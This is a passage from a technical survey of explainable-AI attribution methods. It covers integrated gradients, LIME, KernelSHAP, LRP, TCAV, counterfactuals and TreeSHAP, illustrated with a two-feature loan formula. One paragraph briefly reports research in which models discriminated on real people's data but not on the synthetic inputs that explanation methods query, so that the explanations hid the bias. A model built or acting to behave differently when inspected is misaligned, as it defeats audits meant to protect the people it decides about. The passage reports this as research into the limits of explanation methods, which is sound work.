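A slope at one point can also mislead because the model may have levelled off there. Sarpong and Commey's example is f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), which rises from 0 to 0.993 as x goes from 0 to 1 but has a slope of only 0.034 at x = 1. The gradient there would suggest that x hardly matters. In the extreme case of the lender's yes-or-no decision, the output is flat everywhere except at the pass mark, so the gradient is zero for both applicants, even though B would be refused without a steady income.

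Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, addresses this by averaging the slope along a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The number α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. For B, both I and D equal α at every point on the line. The slope for income is 40 + 30α, which averages 55, and the slope for debt is 20 + 30α, which averages 35. These averages must add up to 90, because adding up all the changes along a path gives the difference between its ends. In practice, software adds up the slopes at between 20 and 300 points on the line.

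Any other path from the baseline to B would also total 90 points but might divide them differently. If income changes first and debt second, the split is 40 and 50. The reverse order gives 70 and 20. Shapley values average the results of these two paths, whereas integrated gradients follows the diagonal between them. For this formula, the two methods happen to give the same result.

Shapley values and integrated gradients can differ. Suppose the lender replaced 30ID with 30I²D. Every applicant's score would stay the same, because 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, and so would the Shapley values. But integrated gradients would now give B 60 and 30, because the method depends on how the formula behaves between 0 and 1, where no applicant's values lie. With images, the line from a black picture to a photograph likewise passes through dim versions of the photograph that may not have been in the network's training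 data.

The baseline matters at least as much as the path. If applicant A asks why they got a lower score than B, the natural baseline is B. Integrated gradients and Shapley values then both give 0 for income and −50 for debt, which is much more useful to A than 40 and 0. With a black baseline, every black pixel gets an attribution of 0, even if the network recognises an object by its blackness. Sarpong and Commey recommend a blurred or average image instead.

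Some methods use the structure of a neural network to compute explanations. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output and passes it backwards one layer at a time. In its basic form, each unit divides its share among the units that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed. If a unit received 40 from one unit and 20 from another, two thirds of its share goes to the first and one third to the second. The shares in each layer add up to the output, so LRP divides the whole output among the network's inputs.

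### LIME

LIME arrives at its simple formula in three steps:

1. Sample: make many altered copies of the input and record the model's output for each.
2. Weight: give copies that are closer to the original more influence.
3. Fit: find the simple formula g that minimises

Σ π(z) × [ f(z) − g(z) ]² + Ω(g)

The sum runs over the copies z, each weighted by π(z). The model's output is f(z), and Ω(g) is a penalty for complicated formulas. The coefficients of the formula g are the attributions.

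In tables of data, LIME removes a feature by replacing its value with a different one, so a yes-or-no feature flips. LIME gives A's debt a positive number because removing A's high debt means testing low debt. Ignoring the penalty, the results depend on how much weight each of the lender's four kinds of applicant gets.

| Weight on the applicant, on one change and on two changes | A: income, debt | B: income, debt |
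|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 40, 50 | 70, 50 |
| 1, ½, ¼ | 50, 40 | 60, 40 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 55, 35 | 55, 35 |

The top row uses only the applicant and the nearest alternatives, and matches the gradient for both applicants. The bottom row treats all four kinds alike, so A and B get the same explanation. Between these two rows, A's most important feature changes from debt to income. The lender's formula doesn't determine how wide the neighbourhood should be, so a user who accepts the software's default lets someone else decide which feature ranks as most important.

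A wide neighbourhood can also make the formula inaccurate for the person whose score it is meant to explain. With equal weights, the fitted formula gives B a score of 82.5 instead of 90. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) warns more generally that a local surrogate may agree with the model across most of the sampled neighbourhood but perform poorly near the input. The paper recommends comparing the surrogate with the model on a region that the user has specified.

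Lundberg and Lee found weights that make this kind of fit reproduce Shapley values exactly. If z keeps |z| of the d features and sets the rest to the baseline, its weight is

π(z) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, |z|) × |z| × (d − |z|) ]

where C(d, |z|) is the number of ways to choose |z| features out of d. The weight is infinite when z keeps everything or nothing, so the fitted formula must match the model exactly in those two cases. For B, that means a starting value of 0 and coefficients that add up to 90. The pair closest to the single-feature scores of 40 and 20 is 55 and 35. The method is called KernelSHAP, and it needs no access to the model's internals.

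### Classifying methods by mechanism

Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, sort methods into four classes by how they work. The first is surrogates, such as LIME. The second tests the model's response to local perturbations. It includes occlusion and gradients, and gradients measure the effect of a tiny change. The third, which includes LRP, uses propagation through the model's structure. The fourth, meta-explanations, combines many separate explanations to find patterns. For example, researchers clustered the heatmaps for images that a classifier had labelled "horse", and two of the four clusters showed the classifier relying on a copyright tag instead of the animal.

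Speith thinks that classifying methods by how they compute explanations mainly helps people who want to develop new methods. He puts gradients under "structure" because computing them requires access to the network. Putting them under "perturbation" is also reasonable, since the two terms are not precise enough to exclude either placement.

Covert and colleagues avoid this vagueness by defining one large class mathematically. They show that 26 existing methods all work by removing features, and that three choices specify each of them almost completely:

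- **Removal:** what takes the place of a missing feature, such as zeros, a blur or values from other people.
- **Behaviour:** which quantity the method tracks, such as a single prediction or the model's average error on a dataset.
- **Summary:** how the method condenses the results for many sets of features into a short answer, such as Shapley values or the effect of removing one feature at a time.

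In the lender example, the Shapley values depend on which behaviour is being explained. For B's score, they are 55 for income and 35 for the other feature. For B's approval, counting approval as 1 and refusal as 0, they are ½ each, because losing either one of the features would put B below the pass mark of 60. Saying that "income mattered more" would therefore describe the score correctly but not the decision.

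Because the three choices are independent, combining them also reveals methods nobody has built yet. Covert and colleagues filled some of these gaps by building and comparing more than 60 new combinations in their experiments. A verbal list of classes doesn't reveal such gaps. However, their scheme doesn't cover the many methods that don't remove features, and two of the removal techniques it includes, blurring and LIME's replacement of table values, don't remove features completely by the paper's own definition.

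Sarpong and Commey cover a different range of methods, those that give each feature a share of one prediction, including gradients and LRP. They describe each method by up to five choices: what it means for a feature to be absent, the baseline, the path, the set of altered inputs, and the rule for passing shares back through a network. They then compare the methods in a matrix of mathematical properties, or axioms. Part of it looks like this:

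| Method | Attributions add up to the change in output | The only feature that differs from the baseline gets credit if the output changes | A feature the model ignores gets 0 | Models that compute the same function get the same attributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Integrated gradients | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gradient | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Removing one feature or patch | No | Yes | Sometimes | Yes |
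| LIME | Sometimes | Yes | Sometimes | Yes |

The matrix seems to rate Shapley values too highly in one entry, which is right only for the interventional version. A feature that never changes v(S) always gets a Shapley value of 0, but under the conditional version, a feature that the model ignores can still change v(S), which is how home ownership got 10 points.

Even so, a classification like this has an advantage over a verbal one because it can reveal that two methods are the same. Sarpong and Commey cite a proof by Ancona and colleagues that, for a common type of network without constant terms, one version of LRP is identical to gradient × input. If both highlight the same pixels on such a network, the second result therefore doesn't confirm the first.

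Knowing how an explanation is computed can help trace failures to their causes. LIME and KernelSHAP both query the model on artificial inputs, and Slack and colleagues exploited this by building models that discriminated on real people's data but not on the artificial inputs. Both methods then produced explanations that hid the discrimination. Any method that relies on unrealistic inputs can be fooled in the same way. Some failures only show up in experiments, however. Adebayo and colleagues replaced networks' weights with random numbers and found that guided backpropagation, another explanation method, still produced much the same images, so those images can't have shown users much about what the networks had learned.

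The mathematics doesn't show whether an attribution helps anyone. Suppose the lender tells B that low debt contributed 35 points. B might reasonably conclude that losing it would take away 35 points, but it would take away 50. Sarpong and Commey list this misreading among claims made in published applied papers. They leave open which axioms people want explanations to satisfy, and whether satisfying them makes explanations more useful. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* reports that no existing metric measures whether all groups of people are equally able to understand explanations and act on them.

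### When methods disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) studied how often attribution methods conflict in practice. Of the 25 data scientists interviewed, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. The interviewees cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each one raised or lowered the output. All but one said that the sizes of the attribution scores were not comparable between methods.

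The researchers turned these answers into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the fraction of the top k features that two explanations share. Three stricter versions also require the shared features to have the same rank, the same sign or both. The other two compare how the explanations order a chosen set of features. By these measures, the methods in this section agree perfectly about applicant B, since they all rank income first and give both features a positive number. They disagree about applicant A, because SHAP ranks income first and the gradient ranks debt first.

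Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient-based methods on tables, text and images. One table held seven features for each of 4,937 defendants, with labels based on their COMPAS risk scores. For a neural network trained on this table, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for some defendants. Poor sampling is unlikely to be the reason, because the researchers calculated the Shapley values exactly from all 128 subsets of the seven features and ran the other methods until the results settled.

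Methods of the same class often disagreed as much as methods of different classes. On tabular data, the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. This may be because the first pair measures how sensitive the output is to each feature, while the second measures how much each feature contributed. For Applicant A, the gradient gives 40 and 50, while gradient × input and integrated gradients both give 40 and 0. The term "gradient-based" refers to the calculation all four methods share and doesn't reflect this difference in what they measure.

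Explanation methods disagreed more on text than on tabular data. On text, most pairs of methods matched on fewer than 10% of the top words when the words' ranks also had to match. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored large regions of each picture, had a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical order. The correlation was only 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels. Krishna and colleagues suggest that more features and more complex models both make agreement less likely.

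They also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 25 researchers and practitioners and asked which one they would rely on. Participants chose KernelSHAP in 67% of its disagreements and gradient × input in only 7%. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or publication date, and another third were that the explanation matched their intuition. Relying on intuition is worrying because people who pick the explanation that looks right will tend to miss the faults that explanations are supposed to reveal. Of the 14 participants who had encountered such conflicts in their own work, only two proposed measuring which explanation was more faithful.

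One response is to change the model. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) lets developers control how much explanation methods disagree during training. The lender could do something similar by switching to 40I + 30D, which keeps every approval and refusal. Removal, Shapley values, gradients and integrated gradients would then all give B 40 for I and 30 for D. This agreement is genuine because the new formula has no interaction to divide. In a large network, however, the methods could agree and all be wrong, so developers would still need to test faithfulness separately.

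Sarpong and Commey argue that most reported conflicts reveal little about the model, because the methods were measuring different things. They would first check that both methods explain the same output in terms of the same features, next that both use the same baseline and treat missing features in the same way, and finally that neither result is a sampling error. They count a conflict as a substantive disagreement only if it remains after all three checks. They also cite a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no attribution method can have every property on a short list of desirable ones, and conclude that disagreement is unavoidable. The proof gives reason to doubt that one method could settle every dispute, but it doesn't show that two methods must differ on any particular input.

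## What an explanation contains and how it is shown

Even when two methods agree, their users may see quite different things, because software can present the same result in several ways. Applicant B's Shapley values are 55 points for income and 35 for low debt. The lender could send B a table:

| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| Steady income | 55 |
| Low debt | 35 |

It could also send a bar chart, in which each block is worth five points:

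```
Steady income  ███████████
Low debt       ███████
```

Or it could send a sentence: "You scored 90 points, 55 for your steady income and 35 for your low debt." Each of these formats presents the same content, a feature attribution. Explanations with different content can also share a format, such as a bar chart of applicant A's gradients (40 and 50) and one of A's Shapley values (40 and 0).

Most methods supply one or more of six kinds of content: feature attributions, rules, a surrogate model, examples (such as past applicants who resemble A), a counterfactual, and the influence of a concept. Speith calls this dimension the "result" of a method and keeps it separate from output format. Speith gives it only three categories: surrogate models, feature relevance and examples.

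Changing an explanation's format can accidentally change its content. The method in *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (2026) computes SHAP contributions, puts each feature into words and joins the phrases into a text. If such a program shortened B's sentence to "mainly because of your steady income", B could no longer work out the numbers.

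### Vilone and Longo's five formats

Vilone and Longo (2021), in *Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods through Their Output Formats*, argue that earlier surveys had overlooked format. They searched Google Scholar for "explainable artificial intelligence", "explainable machine learning" and "interpretable machine learning", and found relevant articles only in the first ten pages of results. That gave them about 170 peer-reviewed publications. They then followed the reference lists until nothing new turned up, which added about 50. They left out papers that merely applied existing methods. Their earlier review, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2020), covered about 350 papers and already described explanations as coming in different formats, but the 2021 paper sorts the methods themselves into five:

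- numerical: single numbers, vectors or matrices, such as B's 55 and 35
- rules: if-then statements, such as "if the applicant has no steady income, refuse"
- textual: written or spoken statements in ordinary language
- visual: heat maps, graphs and other pictures
- mixed: combinations of these, such as a heat map with a caption

They think pictures are probably the most natural format, and say many people find numbers dull and hard to understand. But in *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what explanations EU data protection law requires, experts found SHAP plots confusing, and one thought plain text would probably suit an average consumer better. Another comment was that consumers could use the plot to contest a decision without understanding it, because it would show them where to ask further questions.

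The five formats don't fully separate format from content. A rule, for example, is content that software can write out or draw as a tree. Vilone and Longo illustrate rule-based explanations with a drawn decision tree and numerical ones with bar plots. Their "mixed" class also includes methods that don't mix formats but present similar or contrasting cases, because the format of a case depends on the model's input, such as a row of figures for a loan model or a photograph for an image model.

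As a result, counterfactual methods are spread across several classes. Feature Tweaking, which computes how far an input must shift to get a different label, is classed as numerical. GLocalX, which extracts rules together with changes that would reverse the outcome, is classed under rules, and DiCE, which generates a varied set of counterfactuals, is classed as mixed. A lender who wanted to tell refused applicants what they could change would have to search all three classes.

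Speith adds two more output formats, arguments and models. An argument lists the features that counted for and against a decision. For applicant A, a steady income counts towards approval and high debt counts against it. But Speith says an argument can present its features visually, textually or numerically, which makes it look more like a way of organising content than a format. The model format applies when the user receives a surrogate or modified model with no further processing. Surrogate models are already one of Speith's results, so this format also records what the explanation contains.

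*Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) surveyed 100 articles, 85 of which described their explanation design in detail, and recorded the medium, the type of interface and whether users could interact with the explanation. Chatbots and pop-up messages used only text, while dashboards relied mainly on visuals. Designers may therefore often choose a format to fit the product, regardless of the explanation method.

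### Finding a counterfactual

Wachter and colleagues find counterfactuals by reversing the usual training procedure. Training keeps the records fixed and adjusts the model's parameters, whereas their search keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the input. It looks for the x′ that minimises

λ [ f(x′) − y′ ]² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the original input, x′ is the changed input, f is the model, y′ is the desired output and d measures the distance between the two inputs. The first term penalises missing the desired output, and the second penalises large changes. The program solves the problem repeatedly, raising λ between attempts, until the output is close enough to y′. It starts from several random points because a single search can get stuck on a poor solution. The different end points can give the user several counterfactuals to choose from.

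Applicant A (I = 1, D = 0) scores 40 and needs 60. If the search may use any values between 0 and 1, the nearest solution is D = 0.4, since 40 + 50 × 0.4 = 60. But debt is either low or not, so A cannot act on this. If the search may use only 0 and 1, low debt (D = 1) would raise the score to 90, which is 30 away from the target. A's present score is only 20 away, so the search would return no change.

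The lender can fix this by letting f be the decision, with 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, and setting y′ to 1. Only applicants with both a steady income and low debt then reach the target. A differs from them only in debt, so the search finds the right change.

For inputs such as income and age, the result depends heavily on how the lender measures distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

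where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance between people's values for feature k and the median. Dividing by it puts pounds and years on a comparable scale. Adding up absolute differences also favours solutions that change only a few features, which makes for shorter explanations. (For a yes-or-no feature the MAD is zero whenever most people share the same answer, so the lender would need another scale for I and D.)

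Wachter and colleagues tried several distance measures on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam scores and race. They searched for changes that would have given each student an average prediction. With ordinary squared distance, the search returned meaningless values for race, such as 0.3, where 0 stood for white and 1 for black. When they allowed only 0 and 1, the search changed every black student's race to white and gave one student an earlier grade average of −1.6. Adjusting the distance for how much each feature varies brought the grades back to a sensible range.

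The counterfactuals that changed race are evidence that the network's predictions for those students depended on race. A counterfactual that does not change race is not evidence that a prediction was independent of it, because a counterfactual describes only some of the facts on which a decision depends.

Useful counterfactual explanations are harder to produce for images. Researchers already knew how to change the label a model gives an image by making alterations that people can barely see, called adversarial perturbations. An image altered this way satisfies the formula for a counterfactual very well but explains almost nothing. Wachter and colleagues suggest that such an image lies slightly outside the space of real images, and conclude that a counterfactual must be possible as well as close to the original.

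### Scoring a concept with TCAV

A counterfactual for a loan model can refer to income and debt because the model's inputs already have names. TCAV, from Kim and colleagues, is for networks whose inputs are pixels. To measure whether stripes matter to the label "zebra", it works as follows:

1. The user collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. For some concepts, 30 pictures were enough.
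2. The network processes both sets, and software records the activations in one layer.
3. A simple linear classifier learns a boundary between the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector, v, is the direction perpendicular to that boundary, pointing towards the striped side.
4. For each zebra picture x, software computes how quickly the network's zebra output h rises as the layer's activations a(x) move in direction v:

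   S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v

5. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra pictures for which S(x) is above zero.
6. The software repeats the procedure with new random pictures, typically 500 times, and tests whether the scores differ reliably from 0.5.

Suppose the layer has only two units, v is (0.6, 0.8), and the gradient for one zebra picture is (2, −1). Then S = 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4, so stripes push this picture towards "zebra". If three other pictures give 0.1, 2.0 and −0.3, the score is 3/4, because stripes pushed the output upwards in three of the four pictures. The 0.1 counts as much as the 2.0, so the score doesn't mean that stripes account for three quarters of the output.

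The last step is necessary because any set of pictures, even a random one, produces a vector. In one layer of a network that Kim and colleagues tested, dots scored high for zebras, but the significance test rejected the result.

They also applied TCAV to a model that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The model often rated mild cases as moderate. TCAV gave one type of aneurysm a relatively high score for the mild grade, although doctors associate it with a more severe grade. The doctor they consulted wanted the model to give it less weight. A heat map could have shown which parts of each photograph influenced the model, but the doctor would have had to work out the medical concept by looking through the pictures one by one.

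### Heat maps, counterfactuals and other hard cases

Recording an explanation's content separately from its format resolves most of the surveys' disagreements about these methods. The third column below gives Vilone and Longo's classifications, some as Speith reports them.

| Method | Content | Format in the survey | Another possible format |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Feature attribution | Numerical | Bar chart |
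| Integrated gradients | Feature attribution | Visual | List of numbers |
| LIME | Surrogate model and feature attribution | Mixed | Sentence |
| DiCE | Counterfactuals | Mixed | Sentence |
| TCAV | Influence of a concept | Numerical | Bar chart |

SHAP and integrated gradients both give B 55 and 35, yet the survey puts them in different classes, probably because researchers often use integrated gradients on images, where a list of many thousands of pixel values would be unreadable. A heat map makes such a list readable, so it is a way of showing attributions and not a separate kind of explanation. In activation maximisation, by contrast, the picture is itself the content of the explanation. The method alters an image until it excites a chosen unit as strongly as possible, which produces a kind of artificial example.

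Counterfactuals are harder to place. Among the surveys Speith compared, one calls them local explanations and another example-based. Speith puts them under feature relevance, while Wachter and colleagues say they fall outside all earlier taxonomies. "Local" is correct, but it describes scope and applies equally to LIME. "Example-based" partly fits, since an approved applicant with A's income and low debt is an example of someone who gets a loan. But a real past applicant who resembles A might differ in several features, and A couldn't tell which ones mattered.

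The counterfactual also partly fits under feature relevance, because it singles out debt. But A's Shapley values of 40 and 0 don't show that low debt would lead to approval. Unlike an example or a list of shares, a counterfactual specifies that a particular change would produce a particular output, which is a good reason to count it as its own kind of content.

TCAV has been just as hard to classify, and surveys have called it a concept model and a meta-explanation. Speith again proposes feature relevance, with a subcategory for user-defined features. This seems reasonable as long as nobody expects the scores for concepts such as stripes and dots to have a meaningful sum, as Shapley values do.

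### Whether format affects understanding and reliance

A fair test of an explanation's format keeps its content constant. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026) gave identical explanations, as text or as audio, to people working with an AI agent. Average performance was 112.86 with text and 116.00 with audio, a difference well within what chance could produce (p = 0.745). But the comparison involved only 24 people and their results varied a lot, so it could easily have missed a real effect. One participant in the text group hadn't noticed the explanations.

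*User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (2025) tested different ways of marking the words in medical documents that received the most attention from a model. How helpful people found the marked words depended on both the visual style and the type of article, but even the best ratings were only about 3 out of 5.

*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) examined visualizations of biased models and listed the design choices that distinguish them, such as what the colours mean and whether numbers are printed. Some of these choices, including whether the visualization explicitly shows how strongly a feature affected the output, can change how well people understand it and how biased they think the model is. The visualizations also differed in content, from feature contributions to if-then rules, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of format. People who understood the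 visualizations better trusted the models less, which is appropriate because the models were biased.

Saliency maps did badly in an experiment by Kim and colleagues. The researchers trained networks on pictures with captions written into them, then tested each network on pictures without captions to find out whether it relied on the picture or the caption. Fifty people tried to tell from saliency maps which of the two mattered more. They were right 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and they were as likely to be very confident in a wrong answer as in a right one. TCAV scores matched the known answers closely, but the participants didn't see these scores, so the experiment doesn't show that people would have understood them any better than the maps.

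Adding text to visual explanations seems to help. In *Explaining Facial Expression Recognition* (2025), people who saw both did significantly better on one measure of accuracy than people who saw only the visual explanation. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) added AI-written text to seven kinds of chart, including heat maps and SHAP plots, and perceived understanding rose for all seven, by 0.189 to 0.528. The text may have told people things that the pictures didn't, so neither result isolates the effect of format.

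Perceived understanding is also weak evidence. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) notes that people often think they understand more than they do. Participants in *Engaging with AI* (2025) rated a system as more complex and more reliable after using its textual explanations. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) makes a stricter comparison. It supplies SHAP values and error statistics, with or without a narrative that restates them, and asks how large the error in a prediction is. It concludes that such narratives work as "trust heuristics rather than decision aids".

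Presentation can also change how often people follow advice without improving their judgement. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which an AI gave correct advice in 75% of cases. Participants saw its advice either as a whole or broken down by type of input, with or without explanations. These conditions affected how often participants followed the AI but not how well they told good advice from bad. When they overrode the AI, they were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. Overriding at random would introduce about three errors for each one corrected, so participants were at best somewhat better than chance at spotting the AI's mistakes.

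## Methods for any model and methods for one kind

Applicant A and the lender may both want an explanation of A's refusal, but the lender can read the formula, 40I + 20D + 30ID, while A can at most submit applications and see the results. Surveys record this difference in a dimension often called type. A model-agnostic method needs only a model's inputs and outputs, so it works on any kind of model. A model-specific method needs the internals of one kind of model, such as the gradients of a neural network.

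### Levels of access

Both categories cover more than one level of access.

| What the user can get | What it reveals about the lender | Methods that can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions only | Only applicants with both features get loans | Counterfactuals found by trial and error |
| Scores or probabilities | The four kinds of applicant score 0, 20, 40 and 90 | LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion |
| Gradients | For A, slopes of 40 for income and 50 for debt | Gradient × input, integrated gradients |
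| All parameters and the structure | The formula itself | Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) |

The levels overlap. Someone who can see scores needs only four queries to recover the lender's whole formula, in which income alone scores 40, low debt alone scores 20, and the two together score 30 more than their sum. With 20 yes-or-no features, however, there would be over a million kinds of applicant to try. A user can also estimate a gradient from scores by changing one input slightly at a time. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, this takes about 150,000 queries, whereas someone with the network's weights can compute the gradient in one backward pass.

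A method labelled "model-agnostic" can still require a particular kind of output from the model. In *Explainability Fact Sheets*, Sokol and Flach (2019) propose a standard form for documenting explanation methods and fill one in for LIME. They call LIME model-agnostic but note that its official software fits a linear regression to the model's outputs, so a classifier must supply probabilities. If the lender tells A only "refused", A can't use that software as it stands.

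Sokol and Flach also add a middle class. In their scheme, a model-agnostic method works with any family of models, a class-specific method works with one family (such as linear or logical models), and a model-specific method works with a single type, such as decision trees. Gradient methods fit the middle class because they work on any model whose output varies smoothly with its input. These models include most neural networks and, loosely speaking, the lender's formula, but not decision trees, whose outputs change in jumps. LRP is narrower because it needs a network with layers. The line between a family and a type is rather loose, since decision trees are themselves a family of logical models. A list of the models a method supports would probably be more useful than any of the three labels.

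### The 1995 classification of rule extraction

The distinction dates from at least 1995, when researchers were already trying to turn trained neural networks into if-then rules. *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) introduced a taxonomy for this work with five criteria. One of them, translucency, is how much a method uses the network's internals. *Rule Extraction from Support Vector Machines* (Diederich, 2008) describes the two ends of this scale, "decompositional" and "pedagogical".

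Suppose the lender uses a network with a single unit that computes 40I + 30D and approves anyone who reaches 60. A decompositional method reads the weights and looks for combinations of inputs that are enough to activate the unit. Income alone gives 40 and low debt alone gives 30, but together they give 70, so the rule is "if steady income and low debt, approve". In a larger network, the method does this for every unit, then merges the results into rules that lead from inputs to outputs.

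A pedagogical method would find the same rule without using the 40 or the 30. It feeds applicants' data to the network, records the decisions and looks for rules that reproduce them. Eclectic methods combine the two approaches. DEDEC, for example, analyses the weights to choose which inputs to include in the rules.

Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* presents TREPAN, a pedagogical method that fits a decision tree to a network's predictions. An ordinary tree-building program has fewer and fewer records to use as it moves down the tree. TREPAN can generate new inputs and use the network to label them, so it considers at least 1,000 examples before choosing each test. On four datasets, its trees matched the networks' predictions on 85.7% to 95.9% of test cases. On the heart disease data, the network was 84.5% accurate, TREPAN's tree 81.8%, and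 a tree that a standard program learned directly from the data 71.0%. Craven and Shavlik pointed out that their method could also be applied to other opaque models, which makes it model-agnostic in today's terms.

In *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023) reviewed 89 papers. They classed every pedagogical method as model-agnostic and every decompositional or eclectic method as model-specific. The newer term "model-specific" therefore covers both methods that examine every unit and methods that use only a little information from the weights.

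The three old classes were hard to apply, as validity interval analysis (VIA), from Thrun's *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, shows. VIA tests a proposed rule by checking whether the ranges it allows for inputs and outputs are consistent with the activations in between. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, classifies VIA as pedagogical, while El Mekkaoui and colleagues call it eclectic. Zhou's choice makes sense if methods are classified by what their rules describe, because VIA's rules link inputs directly to outputs. But VIA needs the network's weights to check a rule, so it is model-specific if methods are classified by the access they require. Zhou also reports that Tickle, Andrews and colleagues (1998), in *Truth will come to light*, had to add a fourth class, "compositional", mainly for methods that extract finite-state machines from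 recurrent networks.

The 1995 taxonomy had a separate criterion, portability, for whether a method requires a special kind of network or training. El Mekkaoui and colleagues compare it to the stage dimension in one place and to the model-agnostic/model-specific distinction in another, which suggests that it doesn't quite match either. The criterion is still useful because two methods may both read a network's weights, but if one works only on networks trained in a special way, a lender whose network is already running can't use it.

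### How much computation the structure saves

Access to a model's structure can make an exact explanation practical to compute. Calculating exact Shapley values means checking every subset of the features, and 20 features have over a million subsets. *Energy-Based Model for Accurate Estimation of Shapley Values in Feature Attribution* (2024) describes the exact calculation as NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm is fast in every case.

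Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, avoid the problem for models that add up the outputs of many decision trees. If T is the number of trees, L the largest number of end points in a tree, M the number of features and D the greatest depth, the work grows in proportion to

checking every subset: T × L × 2ᴹ

TreeSHAP: T × L × D²

For a model with 1,000 trees of depth D = 10 and M = 100 features, 2ᴹ is about 10³⁰ and D² is 100. TreeSHAP took 0.08 seconds to explain a model of this size.

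The saving comes from knowing which features the model uses. Suppose the lender stores its four scores in a tree that tests income and then debt, but none of the 18 other features the lender records. Someone who sees only outputs would have to try those 18 in every combination to be sure they are irrelevant, while anyone who reads the tree can see that only four subsets matter: neither income nor debt, income alone, debt alone, and both.

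When a feature is absent from a subset, TreeSHAP follows both branches of any test on it and weights them by how many training records went each way. If the four kinds of applicant are equally common, applicant B's values are:

- neither feature known: (0 + 20 + 40 + 90)/4 = 37.5
- income known: (40 + 90)/2 = 65
- debt known: (20 + 90)/2 = 55
- both known: 90

Income adds 27.5 if it comes first and 35 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 31.25. Debt gets (17.5 + 25)/2 = 21.25. The total is 52.5, the gap between B's 90 and the average score. (The earlier values of 55 and 35 compared B with an applicant who had neither feature.)

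Deeper trees test different features on different paths. TreeSHAP goes down each path and tracks what proportion of the feature subsets of each size would follow it. It tracks each size separately because the Shapley formula weights subsets by size. It then adds up the results for all the trees, as the additivity property allows.

Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, compare 24 such algorithms, including shortcuts for linear models and neural networks. They conclude that model-agnostic algorithms are more flexible but rely on sampling, which makes their results somewhat random, and that model-specific algorithms are much faster.

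But reading a model's internals does not always save time. A decompositional method may have to check 2ⁿ combinations for a single unit with n yes-or-no inputs, and early researchers limited the search with rules of thumb. Diederich also reports a proof that an earlier query-based algorithm by Craven and Shavlik can take more than polynomial time in the worst case. Access to the internals helps when the model's structure reduces the work, as the short paths of a decision tree do.

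### What generality costs in faithfulness

Maksymiuk, Gosiewska and Biecek (2020), in *Landscape of R packages for eXplainable Artificial Intelligence*, say the main advantage of model-agnostic methods is that they can be used to compare different models. A developer choosing between a neural network and a collection of trees can explain both in the same way. They add that these explanations may be less accurate, because the methods don't use information about the model's structure.

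An explanation can be faithful even if the method ignores the model's internal structure, though many such methods seem to fall short in practice. Exact Shapley values, for example, require only the model's outputs. In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) rate exact SHAP 5 out of 5 both for including the features that influenced an output and for leaving out those that didn't. They give LIME 2 for each, and warn that approximations such as KernelSHAP can be less faithful than the exact calculation. These scores are the researchers' judgements from the literature, not measurements. Since SHAP and LIME are both model-agnostic, the difference in their scores must come from something else, such as sampling or how well a simple formula fits.

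Methods that learn about a model by changing its inputs may create inputs unlike any in the training data. Critics raise this problem about interventional SHAP, but it applies more generally. TREPAN has it too, because it picks random values for each feature separately. Chen and colleagues point out that replacing a person's gender with the average produces someone half male and half female. In pathology, Innani and colleagues say that blacking out part of a tissue slide creates something that isn't tissue and distorts the resulting attribution. The model does give the recorded outputs for these inputs, but those outputs may be a poor guide to how it behaves on real cases.

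One remedy is to train a second model to estimate which feature values occur together, and use it to fill in missing features. This requires access to plenty of data, which is not implied by the term "model-agnostic". An outsider who can query the lender's model but has no records of other applicants can't tell which combinations are realistic.

TreeSHAP doesn't need to invent applicants, since it averages over end points that training records reached. Lundberg and colleagues define a missing feature by the conditional average, which earlier gave 10 of applicant A's points to home ownership, although the formula ignores it. As a shortcut, TreeSHAP estimates that average from the counts in the tree alone, so a feature that the tree never tests gets 0. That is arguably the better answer, but it is not the exact value that Lundberg and colleagues set out to compute.

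### SHAP, image regions and commercial models

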